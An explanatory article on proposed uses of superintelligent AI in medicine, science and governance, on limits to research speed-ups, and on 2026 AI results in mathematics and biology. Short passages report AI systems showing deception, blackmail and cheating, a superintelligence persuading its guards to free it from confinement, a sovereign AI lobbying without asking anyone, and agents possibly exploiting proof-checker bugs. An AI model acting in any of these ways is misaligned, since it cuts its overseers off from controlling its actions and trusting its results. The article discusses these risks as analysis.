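# Proposed uses of superintelligent AI in medicine, science and governance, and their risks

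## What is superintelligent AI, and what do people propose to use it for?

Superintelligent AI, or superintelligence, is artificial intelligence far more capable than any human at almost every kind of mental work. Nobody has built it, but some companies, including Meta and the start-up Safe Superintelligence, explicitly aim to. Its advocates expect it to cure most diseases, do decades of scientific research in a few years and help governments make better decisions. Many of them also think it would be dangerous. A system that could design medicines might also design weapons, and whoever owned it might gain power that nobody else could check. The system might also act in ways its makers never intended and could not stop.

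### Superintelligence, AGI and "powerful AI"

Superintelligence usually means an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...", a definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. Bostrom's earlier version, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), listed scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among these domains.

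Under this definition, a superintelligence must far outperform the best humans across a wide range of fields. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) pointed out that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify. It was smart only at chess, and even there it was not vastly better than the best players. Companies and the scientific community can do things no individual can, but they do not qualify either. They are too loosely connected to count as one intellect, and in many fields they do worse than a single person. For example, nobody can hold a conversation with "the scientific community". Bostrom left open what a superintelligence is made of and whether it is conscious.

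Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is less demanding than superintelligence. Definitions vary, but most describe a system that can do roughly any mental work a capable person can do. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that do most paid work better than people. An AGI could therefore match a good chemist without greatly exceeding the best one. Bostrom thought the step from AGI to superintelligence might be short, perhaps days, because a machine at human level could improve its own code and hardware.

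*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses the term "powerful AI" instead of AGI, which Amodei finds imprecise and too closely tied to science fiction. He summarizes powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and have every interface available to a person working remotely. It could run laboratory equipment through a computer and work alone for hours, days or weeks at a time. Millions of copies would run at once, at ten to a hundred times human speed.

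It is a little unclear how this relates to superintelligence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* (2025) notes that others might call the same thing AGI, or even artificial superintelligence. A single copy would probably fall short of Bostrom's standard, because it would be smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, while Bostrom's standard requires greatly exceeding everyone in virtually all fields. Millions of fast copies might meet the standard if they coordinated well enough, and Bostrom's 2014 book allows for such a "collective superintelligence". The difference matters because the most concrete predictions about benefits are Amodei's, and they concern the less capable system.

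The word is also used more loosely. In *Building Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI (October 2026) applied it to a system that works in a single domain, diagnostic cases. And as the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026) explained in *What's In A Name? Executive Order Directs Agencies To Say 'Super Intelligence'...*, a US executive order of September 29, 2026 directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" when they mean AI of any kind, without changing the legal definition.

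### Where AI stands in December 2026

The strongest publicly available models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. They work as AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps by themselves using tools such as software or laboratory equipment, and they often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which about 10,000 agents had found in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026). This meets one item in Amodei's definition, proving unsolved theorems. The models do not yet meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, because they are superhuman in some fields but unreliable in others. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) reported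 a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best forecasting bots, which is remarkable but falls short of "greatly exceeds". *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (Sarah Wang, November 2026) found that the model did worse than random guessing at picking which of two AI safety research proposals experts preferred.

### Who proposed what

Bostrom's 1998 paper was mainly a forecast, arguing that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. In 2003 he gave a broad and speculative list of uses: an end to ageing and disease, space travel, fine control of mood, the revival of people from cryonic storage, and "uploading", or copying the structure of a brain into software. He expected most of these to come through molecular manufacturing, a hypothetical technology for building things molecule by molecule. He also argued that a superintelligence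 would be better than people at predicting the results of government policies, so people could delegate many investigations and decisions to it.

The 2014 book focused on the dangers, and Quillette (2024) credits it more than any other book with making concern about AI safety respectable. Academic work still discussed the benefits, though. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) expected advances in medicine, energy, education and transport, economic growth perhaps several orders of magnitude faster, and lifespans no longer limited by ageing. They said these were assumptions for their analysis and that they had not provided sufficient evidence for them.

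By then the people building AI had begun to make similar forecasts. In 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI published recommendations for governing superintelligence, which they thought could arrive within ten years. In his essay *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024), Altman looked forward to fixing the climate and completing our understanding of physics. The central prediction of Amodei's essay, published a month later, is that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, even allowing for the slowness of experiments. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that an end to disease might be within reach in about a decade.

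All of these men have built companies that sell AI, and Amodei concedes that such talk can sound like propaganda. He is much less sure of some parts than others. He calls his ideas about courts and public services vague and possibly utopian, and he sees no strong reason to think that AI inherently favours democracy or peace.

Outside the companies, the Foundation for American Innovation complained in 2025 that people who discuss AI's risks usually mention its benefits only in phrases such as "curing disease", and praised Amodei's essay as one of the few concrete accounts. In an October newspaper column, *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?*, Rafizadeh (2026) still describes the benefits in general terms, writing of machines that redesign their own intelligence and solve problems that might take humans centuries.

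The table sorts the main proposals by field.

| Field | Use | Proponent | What the system would have to do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Prevent or cure most diseases | Amodei, Hassabis | Invent new methods, direct experiments, produce treatments that pass trials | The same biology helps someone make a pathogen |
| Medicine | Slow or stop ageing | Bostrom, Amodei | Find bodily markers that show early whether a drug slows ageing | Only the rich get the treatment |
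| Medicine | Diagnose patients | Microsoft | Ask questions, choose tests, weigh the results | Doctors stop catching its errors |
| Science | Settle open problems in mathematics and physics | Amodei, Altman | Prove theorems, design instruments to collect missing data | A discovery makes mass destruction cheap |
| Science | Develop clean energy and other technology | Bostrom and colleagues, Amodei | Do research and engineering with little human labour | Developers race and skimp on safety |
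| Governance | Plan policy | Bostrom | Predict which policies lead to which results | Officials follow advice they cannot check |
| Governance | Assist courts and public services | Amodei | Apply vague legal standards consistently, find what each citizen is entitled to | Hidden bias, with nobody answerable for it |
| Governance | Find common ground among citizens | Amodei | Gather opinions and propose compromises | Whoever runs the system steers opinion |

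### Tool, oracle, genie, sovereign

The risk of any of these uses depends a good deal on how much the system does by itself. Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes four ways of using a superintelligence. Suppose a research group wants a drug to treat pancreatic cancer.

A tool is software without goals of its own. *Using computers to find a cure*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes what asking one for a cancer cure would involve. The software takes an exact formal description of some process and searches for the settings that give the highest output. If the researchers type "cure cancer", they get an error message. They have to write the description themselves, for instance a model of how candidate molecules bind to a protein the tumour needs, and the program then returns the best-scoring molecules. (Today's language models do accept the two-word request, which makes it harder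 to say which of them are tools.)

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. A group could ask it which molecule would stop a tumour, receive a structure and a recipe, and then decide whether to make the molecule.

The group gives a genie one high-level command, to develop the drug. The system then orders chemicals, runs the laboratory robots, arranges the trial, reports back and waits for the next command. It begins to matter here whether the system follows the words of the command or the intention behind them.

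A sovereign has a broad and lasting mandate, such as reducing cancer deaths, and pursues it as it sees fit. It might develop the drug, but it might also conclude that screening or tobacco taxes would save more lives and lobby legislators without asking anyone.

Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 15*, a study guide to Bostrom's chapter, notes that an AI doing an ordinary office job on its own initiative would count as a sovereign, even though the word suggests a ruler. On her reading, the types of AI differ partly in how goal-directed they are and partly in how much continuing say people have in what they do. Supervision is slow because somebody must be there to give instructions and approve plans, and closely supervised systems may lose out to rivals that act without it. Approving plans also does not always protect people. Bostrom suggested that a genie might describe the outcome of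 a command before carrying it out. Grace replies that the description has to be a summary, and a system that doesn't know where it has misunderstood people's values will not know which details to include.

The types also overlap. Bostrom thought that each could more or less imitate the others. For example, if people follow an oracle's instructions to the letter, it is in effect acting through them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk whom Grace quotes, attacked the idea that an oracle needs no goals. He argued that to answer a hard question well, a system must choose what information to gather and which lines of thought to pursue, and that choosing well is already a kind of goal-seeking.

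Existing products can be sorted the same way if we ignore how intelligent they are. Quillette classed ChatGPT, launched in November 2022, as an oracle, and the customised versions of a year later, which users could link to actions, as genies. The agents of 2026 are genies by that standard, some of them with considerable freedom to act. The system in Amodei's medical predictions is at least a genie too. He describes a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, has them run and invents new methods, and he insists that he does not mean software for analysing data. The largest promised benefits therefore assume a system that acts, and a safety case that works for an oracle does not carry over to such a system.

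### Dual use, alignment and control

Bostrom's 2003 list includes both the elimination of disease and "advanced weaponry, probably capable of safely disarming a nuclear power". Both were to come from molecular manufacturing, which makes it dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge or tools can serve beneficial and harmful ends. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more a person can do with an AI's help than without it. A biologist gets uplift from an AI that helps design a vaccine, and so does a terrorist from one that explains how to grow a virus. The AI need not malfunction for this to happen. Bostrom and colleagues worried about a discovery that would let almost anyone build a "doomsday device" cheaply, so that preventing its use would require global surveillance and cooperation of a kind that does not exist.

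An AI system is aligned to the degree that it pursues what its makers or users intend, and misaligned to the degree that it doesn't. In Bostrom's example of misalignment, a well-meaning team makes a mistake in specifying a goal and creates a superintelligence that turns the Earth into paperclip factories. He also describes a less obvious failure, in which the world looks desirable but has permanently lost something essential to human life. Either would be an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The definition of alignment also leaves open whose intentions count, so a system that serves only its owners is aligned with them, though everyone else may have reason to fear it.

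Current methods do not reliably align AI systems. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei compares training an AI to growing something rather than building it, and reports that AI systems have shown deception, blackmail and cheating. He rejects the view that such training must produce machines that seize power, but considers misalignment a real risk that is hard to fix.

Control is people's ability to direct, correct or shut down an AI system whatever its goals are. It is a backup in case alignment has failed and nobody has noticed. One apparently simple method is to confine the system to an isolated computer that can only exchange text. Bostrom doubted that this would work, because a superintelligence might persuade its guards to let it out. As preliminary evidence, he cited an experiment in which Yudkowsky played the AI and persuaded the person playing the guard to release it.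 A role-playing game between two people is weak evidence about machines, but the guard gave in despite knowing in advance what Yudkowsky would try to do.

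## How much faster would more intelligence make discovery?

Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years depends on how often a shortage of good thinking, rather than something else, holds research up. He argues that a superhuman AI wouldn't transform the world within seconds or days, because hardware takes time to build and experiments take time to run. He also rejects the opposite extreme, that data and social obstacles already limit progress so much that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He doesn't find this view crazy, but says he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very clever people would drastically speed up progress.

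Amodei borrows from economics to find a position between the two. Economists ask how much more a business produces when it adds some labour, land or capital and changes nothing else. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei wants people to ask the same about intelligence. The marginal returns to intelligence on a task are how much more gets done when somebody adds intelligence and changes nothing else.

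### Five limiting factors

Amodei lists five things that can hold a project up however clever the people or machines working on it are.

The speed of the outside world limits any work with cells, animals, materials or people. A cell culture grows at its own pace, and many experiments cannot start until the one before has finished. A lack of data can also limit discovery. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and a superintelligence with the same results might do little better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Intrinsic complexity limits prediction too. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies pulling on one another by gravity, small errors grow exponentially, so even an enormous increase in computing power extends predictions only slightly.

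Human constraints include laws, ethics, habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei cites nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators as technologies that work but that regulation or misplaced fear has held back. Physical laws are the hardest limit. Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many reliable transistors.

Most of these limits weaken with time. An AI might invent a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, or help redesign the clinical trial system. Amodei therefore expects bottlenecks to slow AI at first, and AI to gradually find ways around them, though never around the laws of physics.

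### Why tenfold, and why not a hundredfold

Amodei thinks the returns to intelligence are high in biology because a few discoveries drive, by his estimate, more than half of all progress in the field. He counts roughly one a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general. Many began as small projects that nobody expected much of, so lack of money was probably not the main constraint. Amodei therefore guesses that enough extra talent would raise the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold.

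Dario Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" argues that more intelligence could speed up discovery, citing researchers who made several major discoveries and the roughly 25 years between finding CRISPR in bacteria and using it to edit genes. This evidence is suggestive, but he picked it from successes. People who make one great discovery also get better laboratories and students, which helps explain why they make a second. The CRISPR delay looks like a missed opportunity only in hindsight, because nobody counts the bacterial curiosities that never proved useful.

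Amodei is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could fit into one year, because too many things would have to go right the first time, including animal experiments and the design of new microscopes and laboratories. Yet he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years. Although 1,000 years in ten is the same average pace as 100 in one, the longer period leaves more time for delays. Suppose a line of research needs eight rounds of experiments, each lasting three months and building on the last. It takes two years no matter who runs it, so it cannot be finished in one. A decade is long enough for five such sequences in a row, and with enough money and laboratory space, a thousand could run in parallel.

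### A worked example: Amdahl's law

A formula from computing makes the trade-off exact. In the 1960s the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share among themselves. The same arithmetic works for a research project. Let p be the share of the project's time that goes on thinking, and k how many times faster the thinking becomes. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

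S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

The term 1 − p is the part that takes as long as before, and p/k is what remains of the thinking.

Suppose a ten-year project consists of five years of thinking and five years of waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks 100 times faster would cut the thinking to 18 days, but the experiments would still take five years, so the project would finish only about twice as fast. If nine of the ten years were thinking, it would finish about nine times as fast. To finish ten times as fast, thinking would have to make up about 91% of the original time.

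| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The speeds in the middle columns are the two ends of Amodei's range for powerful AI. At the lower end, even a project that consists almost entirely of thinking would go only about nine times faster. A project could go a hundred times faster at the upper end only if it involved no waiting.

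Progress in mathematics may depend almost entirely on thinking, but progress in biology doesn't. A tenfold gain in biology from faster thinking alone is hard to reconcile with Amodei's own observation that animal experiments can take months and human ones years. AI would also have to shorten those waits, which he expects it to do.

In the formula, this means dividing 1 − p by some number too. Suppose the five years of waiting consist of five one-year experiments. If none depends on another, a laboratory with enough staff and equipment can run all five at once, and the project takes a year and 18 days, nearly ten times faster than before. If each depends on the result of the last, they have to run in sequence, but an AI might still choose them better. Amodei suggests that it could learn more from a first round, so that the second addresses the key questions directly. If three experiments were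 then enough instead of five, the project would take about three years, a bit more than three times faster than before. New methods could also shorten each experiment. The speedup therefore depends a good deal on the length of the chain of dependent experiments, which differs from one problem to the next.

### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) measure "AI research effort" by how many human researchers, working remotely, it would take to contribute as much as all the AI systems in the world.

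Human research effort grows by at most 4% a year. According to figures from early 2025, the cost of running an AI model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would multiply the number of AI researchers by 25 each year, an increase of 2,400%, or 600 times the human rate. This estimate leaves out improvements made after a model's main training, which might raise the multiple to 75. It also assumes that all progress goes into running more copies of the same AI researcher, though developers could instead build smarter ones.

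Such growth has little effect while AI's contribution is small. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI effort will probably match human effort within two decades, perhaps much sooner. The decade of accelerated progress they describe starts soon after that.

More researchers do not bring proportionally more progress, for two reasons. Easy ideas go first: between 1930 and 2020 the effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate. Researchers also duplicate one another's work, so that 100 times the effort in a year is worth only about 30 times the progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse put both effects into a standard equation from growth economics:

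g = α · R^0.75 · A^−2.4

Here g is the growth rate of technology, R is research effort, A is the level of technology already reached and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 accounts for duplicated research, and −2.4 for ideas getting harder to find. To make technology advance ten times faster than usual, effort must first jump about 21.5-fold, because 21.5 to the power 0.75 is 10. It must then grow by 40% a year instead of 4% to keep up as ideas get harder to find. Over ten years, that growth multiplies effort by another 29, for a total rise of about 620-fold. This is the basis for their estimate that a century of progress in a decade takes a 600-fold rise in research effort, roughly a doubling every year.

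Even their conservative scenario goes far beyond this. It assumes that companies can no longer scale up training and that AI does not set off a self-sustaining cycle of improvement in its own software. Research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, which is enough for more than 300 years of progress under the equation.

The equation so far includes only thinking, not experiments or equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that these will slow progress, but not by enough to change their conclusion. They argue that AI could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the most useful experiments. They also point out that even with no progress in medicine, enough progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could add up to a century's worth. That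 is true, but it supports their claim about the overall pace of progress more than the claimed benefits, because new cures would still require progress in medicine.

One model of research effort combines thinking and physical resources by raising each to the power of its weight and multiplying the results. Thinking has a weight of 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70% of research spending, and equipment and physical work have a weight of 0.3. Under this formula, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. If thinking increases 100-fold and the laboratories stay as they are, total research effort rises 25-fold. If thinking increases a million-fold, effort rises about 16,000-fold. Under Amdahl's formula, with thinking taking 70% of the time, the gain is about 3.3-fold in both cases, which is also the maximum. Much of the difference between predicting a modest speed-up and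 predicting an explosion comes from the choice of formula, and nobody has data on a ten-million-fold increase in thinking to show which is right.

In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a more pessimistic version, in which extra researchers help less and less because the remaining experiments have to run one after another. Technology then advances by nearly 20% a year, still more than ten times the normal rate, but they concede that their case is no longer clear, especially if ideas also get harder to find. Overall, they think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

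Physical industry would lag behind. Better designs still have to be built, and a new power plant or high-tech factory takes one to three years, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in ten months. MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the general-purpose robots of early 2025 to an extremely drunk person. People would have to help build the first capable robots, so industrial growth would start gradually. Once robots could make more robots and factories with little human labour, output might double every few years or even every few months.

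They also give roughly even odds that AI research done by AI would speed itself up. Amodei expects AI to help build better AI too, but thinks this will matter less than people imagine, because other limiting factors will still hold back science outside AI. AI researchers were divided as well. In the survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median respondent gave about even odds that a particular argument was broadly correct, namely that AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The typical estimate of the chance of an explosive speed-up was 20% within two years of human-level machine intelligence and 80% within thirty years. The respondents are experts on AI, though, and the pace of discovery depends at least as much on laboratories, factories and regulators.

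### Objections

All these calculations treat intelligence as a single quantity. Critics reply that it is a collection of different abilities, and that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning when a machine can be far ahead in one and behind in another. Amodei acknowledges the dispute in a footnote and sets it aside. But it affects the arithmetic, because the weakest mental ability can limit a project's speed just as a slow experiment can. Suppose thinking takes up 90% of a project's time, split equally between calculation and judging which questions deserve attention. If AI makes the calculation 100 times faster but the judging only three times faster, the project speeds up about fourfold. If AI made all the thinking 100 times faster, the project would speed up about ninefold.

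Advocates also seldom explain how more ability would lead to a particular solution. MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation relates research effort to a rate of progress without modelling individual discoveries. Amodei does better, since he names the kind of discovery he wants more of and gives reasons to think that a shortage of talent limits it. But he says that his list of outcomes, which includes the elimination of most cancer, rests on no rigorous method and will almost certainly prove wrong in its details. Test scores don't provide the missing explanation either. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* observes that the easier a task is to measure, the less likely it is to resemble the complex work that professionals do.

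The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus on a later step, the adoption of new technology. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They distinguish three stages: inventing new methods, developing products, and people and organisations slowly learning to use them. Each stage has its own speed limit. A better model can reach millions of people overnight, but a hospital or ministry still has to change its routines, its rules and sometimes the law. Their September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay.

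Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI tends to speed up steps that aren't the bottleneck. Earlier waves of computing have already made the easy steps fast, and the rest are often slowed by regulation or other outside constraints. They think competition in scientific research can also turn higher productivity into an arms race that brings society little benefit. They expect slow effects even if AI keeps improving quickly, so they say no single breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. But they admit they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

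These writers disagree partly because they estimate different things. Amodei, like MacAskill and Moorhouse, mainly estimates how fast people or machines make discoveries, while Narayanan and Kapoor estimate how fast those discoveries change ordinary life. A decade could bring a century's worth of discoveries that then take several more decades to reach most people. That delay would matter a great deal for a cancer drug but hardly at all for a mathematical proof.

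### A measured bottleneck: writing software

Software is one of the few fields where researchers have measured how far a speed-up in one step carries through to the finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026 on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared their later activity. As a check, they repeated the analysis for coding tools without AI.

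The developers adopted three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that write code alongside the developer; and agents that work alone until they finish a task. With all three, commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180%, projects by 50% and software releases by only 30%.

| Stage of the work | Output with all three kinds of AI tool, compared with none |
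|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

By Amdahl's formula, a 17-fold rise in code and a 1.3-fold rise in releases would mean that writing code was only about a quarter of the job. Somebody still has to review the changes, fit them together and decide that the product is ready. Demirer told MIT Sloan in September 2026 that developers report doing in minutes what used to take a day. Even if those reports are accurate, the product may not come out much sooner.

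Demirer and colleagues also estimate how easily AI's output at one stage can replace human effort at the next. This measure, called the elasticity of substitution, is 0.25 in their study. It is 1 in MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula for thinking and equipment and 0.5 in Amdahl's law, so human effort was a tighter bottleneck in this study than Amdahl's law implies. At 0.25, unlimited help with 70% of the work in a single stage would raise output by only about 50%.

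The researchers studied software, not science, and they warn against applying their numbers to other fields. They could judge quality only indirectly, and they had no data on programs that companies build for their own use. The bottleneck can also change. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, and later tools brought the total increase to 30%, partly because agents also help with stages after the code is written. An AI that could review code as reliably as it writes code would presumably increase releases further.

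Producing more is useful only if people want the results. A study of four large software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, found that the number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. Either many of the extra apps are poor or people take time to find them, and it is not yet possible to tell which from the data.

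## Could it solve the open problems of mathematics and science?

In 2026 AI solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Its results in the experimental sciences are more modest, largely because answers there are harder to check. An AI that can try thousands of ideas gains most where it can quickly learn which of them work. A computer can check a proof within hours or days, while a claim about an enzyme takes laboratory work and a claim about a new particle may take an accelerator that nobody has built yet.

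### Mathematics

All the proofs described below are written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Translating a proof into Lean used to take years. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a multi-year community project to do this for Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Claude completed the translation in 11 days, largely by itself, and wrote 13 million lines of code.

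The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning that its speed somewhere becomes infinite within a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that blowup can happen in three dimensions when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours and produced some 130 billion tokens, on the order of 100 billion words. Writing and checking a version in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, took another 17 hours. An outside estimate puts the cost at several million to ten million dollars for a paying customer, and perhaps one million for OpenAI.

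Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on the same kind of problem with AI's help. Terence Tao (2026), a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, explained their strategy, which builds on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster and Alpöge start with a flow and add a small, fine ripple in one place. The larger flow amplifies the ripple exponentially until the ripple dominates, and then they add a still finer one. If each round took half as long as the last, for example, infinitely many rounds would fit into a finite time, and the flow would break down at the end of that time.

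"The Navier–Stokes problem" usually means the version without an outside force. Buckmaster and Alpöge settled that version too, again with heavy use of AI, and released the proof on November 20. With Matei Coiculescu, they did the same for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.

Three days later Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson (November 2026) discussed them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. Both multiply together one entry from each row, with no two from the same column, and repeat this for every possible choice. The permanent is the sum of all these products, and the determinant is the same sum with a minus sign on half of them. For a table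 with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc and the determinant is ad − bc.

A 30-by-30 table has more than 10³² products, but the determinant's minus signs allow cancellation, so a computer can find it in fewer than 20,000 arithmetic steps. Nobody had found a comparable shortcut for the permanent, and the new proofs show that none exists. The number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. The proofs do not settle P versus NP, which is a separate question.

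On December 2 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. A rotation in ordinary space moves almost every direction but leaves its axis in place. Mathematicians asked whether something similar always happens in infinitely many dimensions, specifically whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. A Hilbert space generalises ordinary space, and a bounded operator is a transformation that stretches vectors by no more than some fixed factor. The paper constructs an operator with no such subspace, so the answer is no. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer checkers, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus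 fronteras, December 2026).

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, was the best known of these problems. It concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and is extended to complex numbers. The hypothesis states that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones, lie on the line of numbers with real part 1/2. The zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. For example, about 38 billion of the numbers up to a trillion are prime, and the hypothesis guarantees that a standard formula differs from the exact count by at most about 1.1 million. Computers had already counted the primes that far, but the guarantee now extends to numbers of any size.

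On November 20 Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and no conventional paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) followed a day later and certified the proof after four checks:

- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
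- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly the Mathlib statement, and not something that merely resembles it.
- Several independent programs checked every step of the exported proof.

The last check guards against bugs in Lean itself. In September, the security company Trail of Bits found a bug that made Lean accept a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI has become very good at finding such bugs. Some people feared that an agent might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics, but Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless somebody asked it to. To be safe, Breitner wrote a checker, formally proved never to accept a false proof, and the community used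 it on Alpöge's code.

*Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026) argues that Claude could not have produced the proof alone, because an exceptionally talented mathematician guided it for months. That may be true of this proof, but an earlier result needed much less guidance. In August an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training told an unreleased model to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left every mathematical choice to it. The model proved that more than 66% of the zeros lie on the critical line, up from the previous best of about 42%. It started with more than 600 ideas and coordinated about sixty other agents. Mathematicians then condensed the argument and checked it for gaps.

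Few people expected the full proof so soon. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that forecasters with strong track records had given AI or anyone else a 10% chance of solving another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year. Williams also cautions that the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and programming.

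A famous proof may also have little practical use. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) pointed out that people who simulate fluids already know well what their methods can and cannot do. A mathematical example of blowup would interest them but wouldn't radically change weather prediction.

### Biology: the ART enzyme system

Logic alone cannot settle whether a claim in biology is true. AlphaFold, AI's best-known success in the field, learned from protein structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring, and its database now holds predictions for more than 200 million proteins. But King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, notes that people generally choose the problem such a program works on and the measure of its success. King's own robot scientist, Adam, went further in the 2000s by forming hypotheses, choosing which to pursue and running experiments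 to test them, but it worked only in yeast genetics.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported a discovery by agents with a much broader ability to search and reason. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how they made it. Anthropic's biologists gave the agents one brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. Reverse transcriptases are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and bacteria often use them to defend against viruses. For each task, one agent planned and did the work while a second reviewed it, and the agents opened new tasks as they went.

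The agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input, over 949 sessions. They recovered about 200,000 clusters of the enzyme, scored 3,564 families of proteins that might work alongside it, and filed 19 reports for people to read. One report began with a detour, when an agent reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before reporting the find, it counted the repeats, checked published research and looked for similar known systems.

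The team named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It is found in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria and consists of the enzyme, a partner gene, and an array of 3 to 21 evenly spaced copies of a short repeat. The layout resembles that of CRISPR, but ART lacks the genes that accompany CRISPR arrays.

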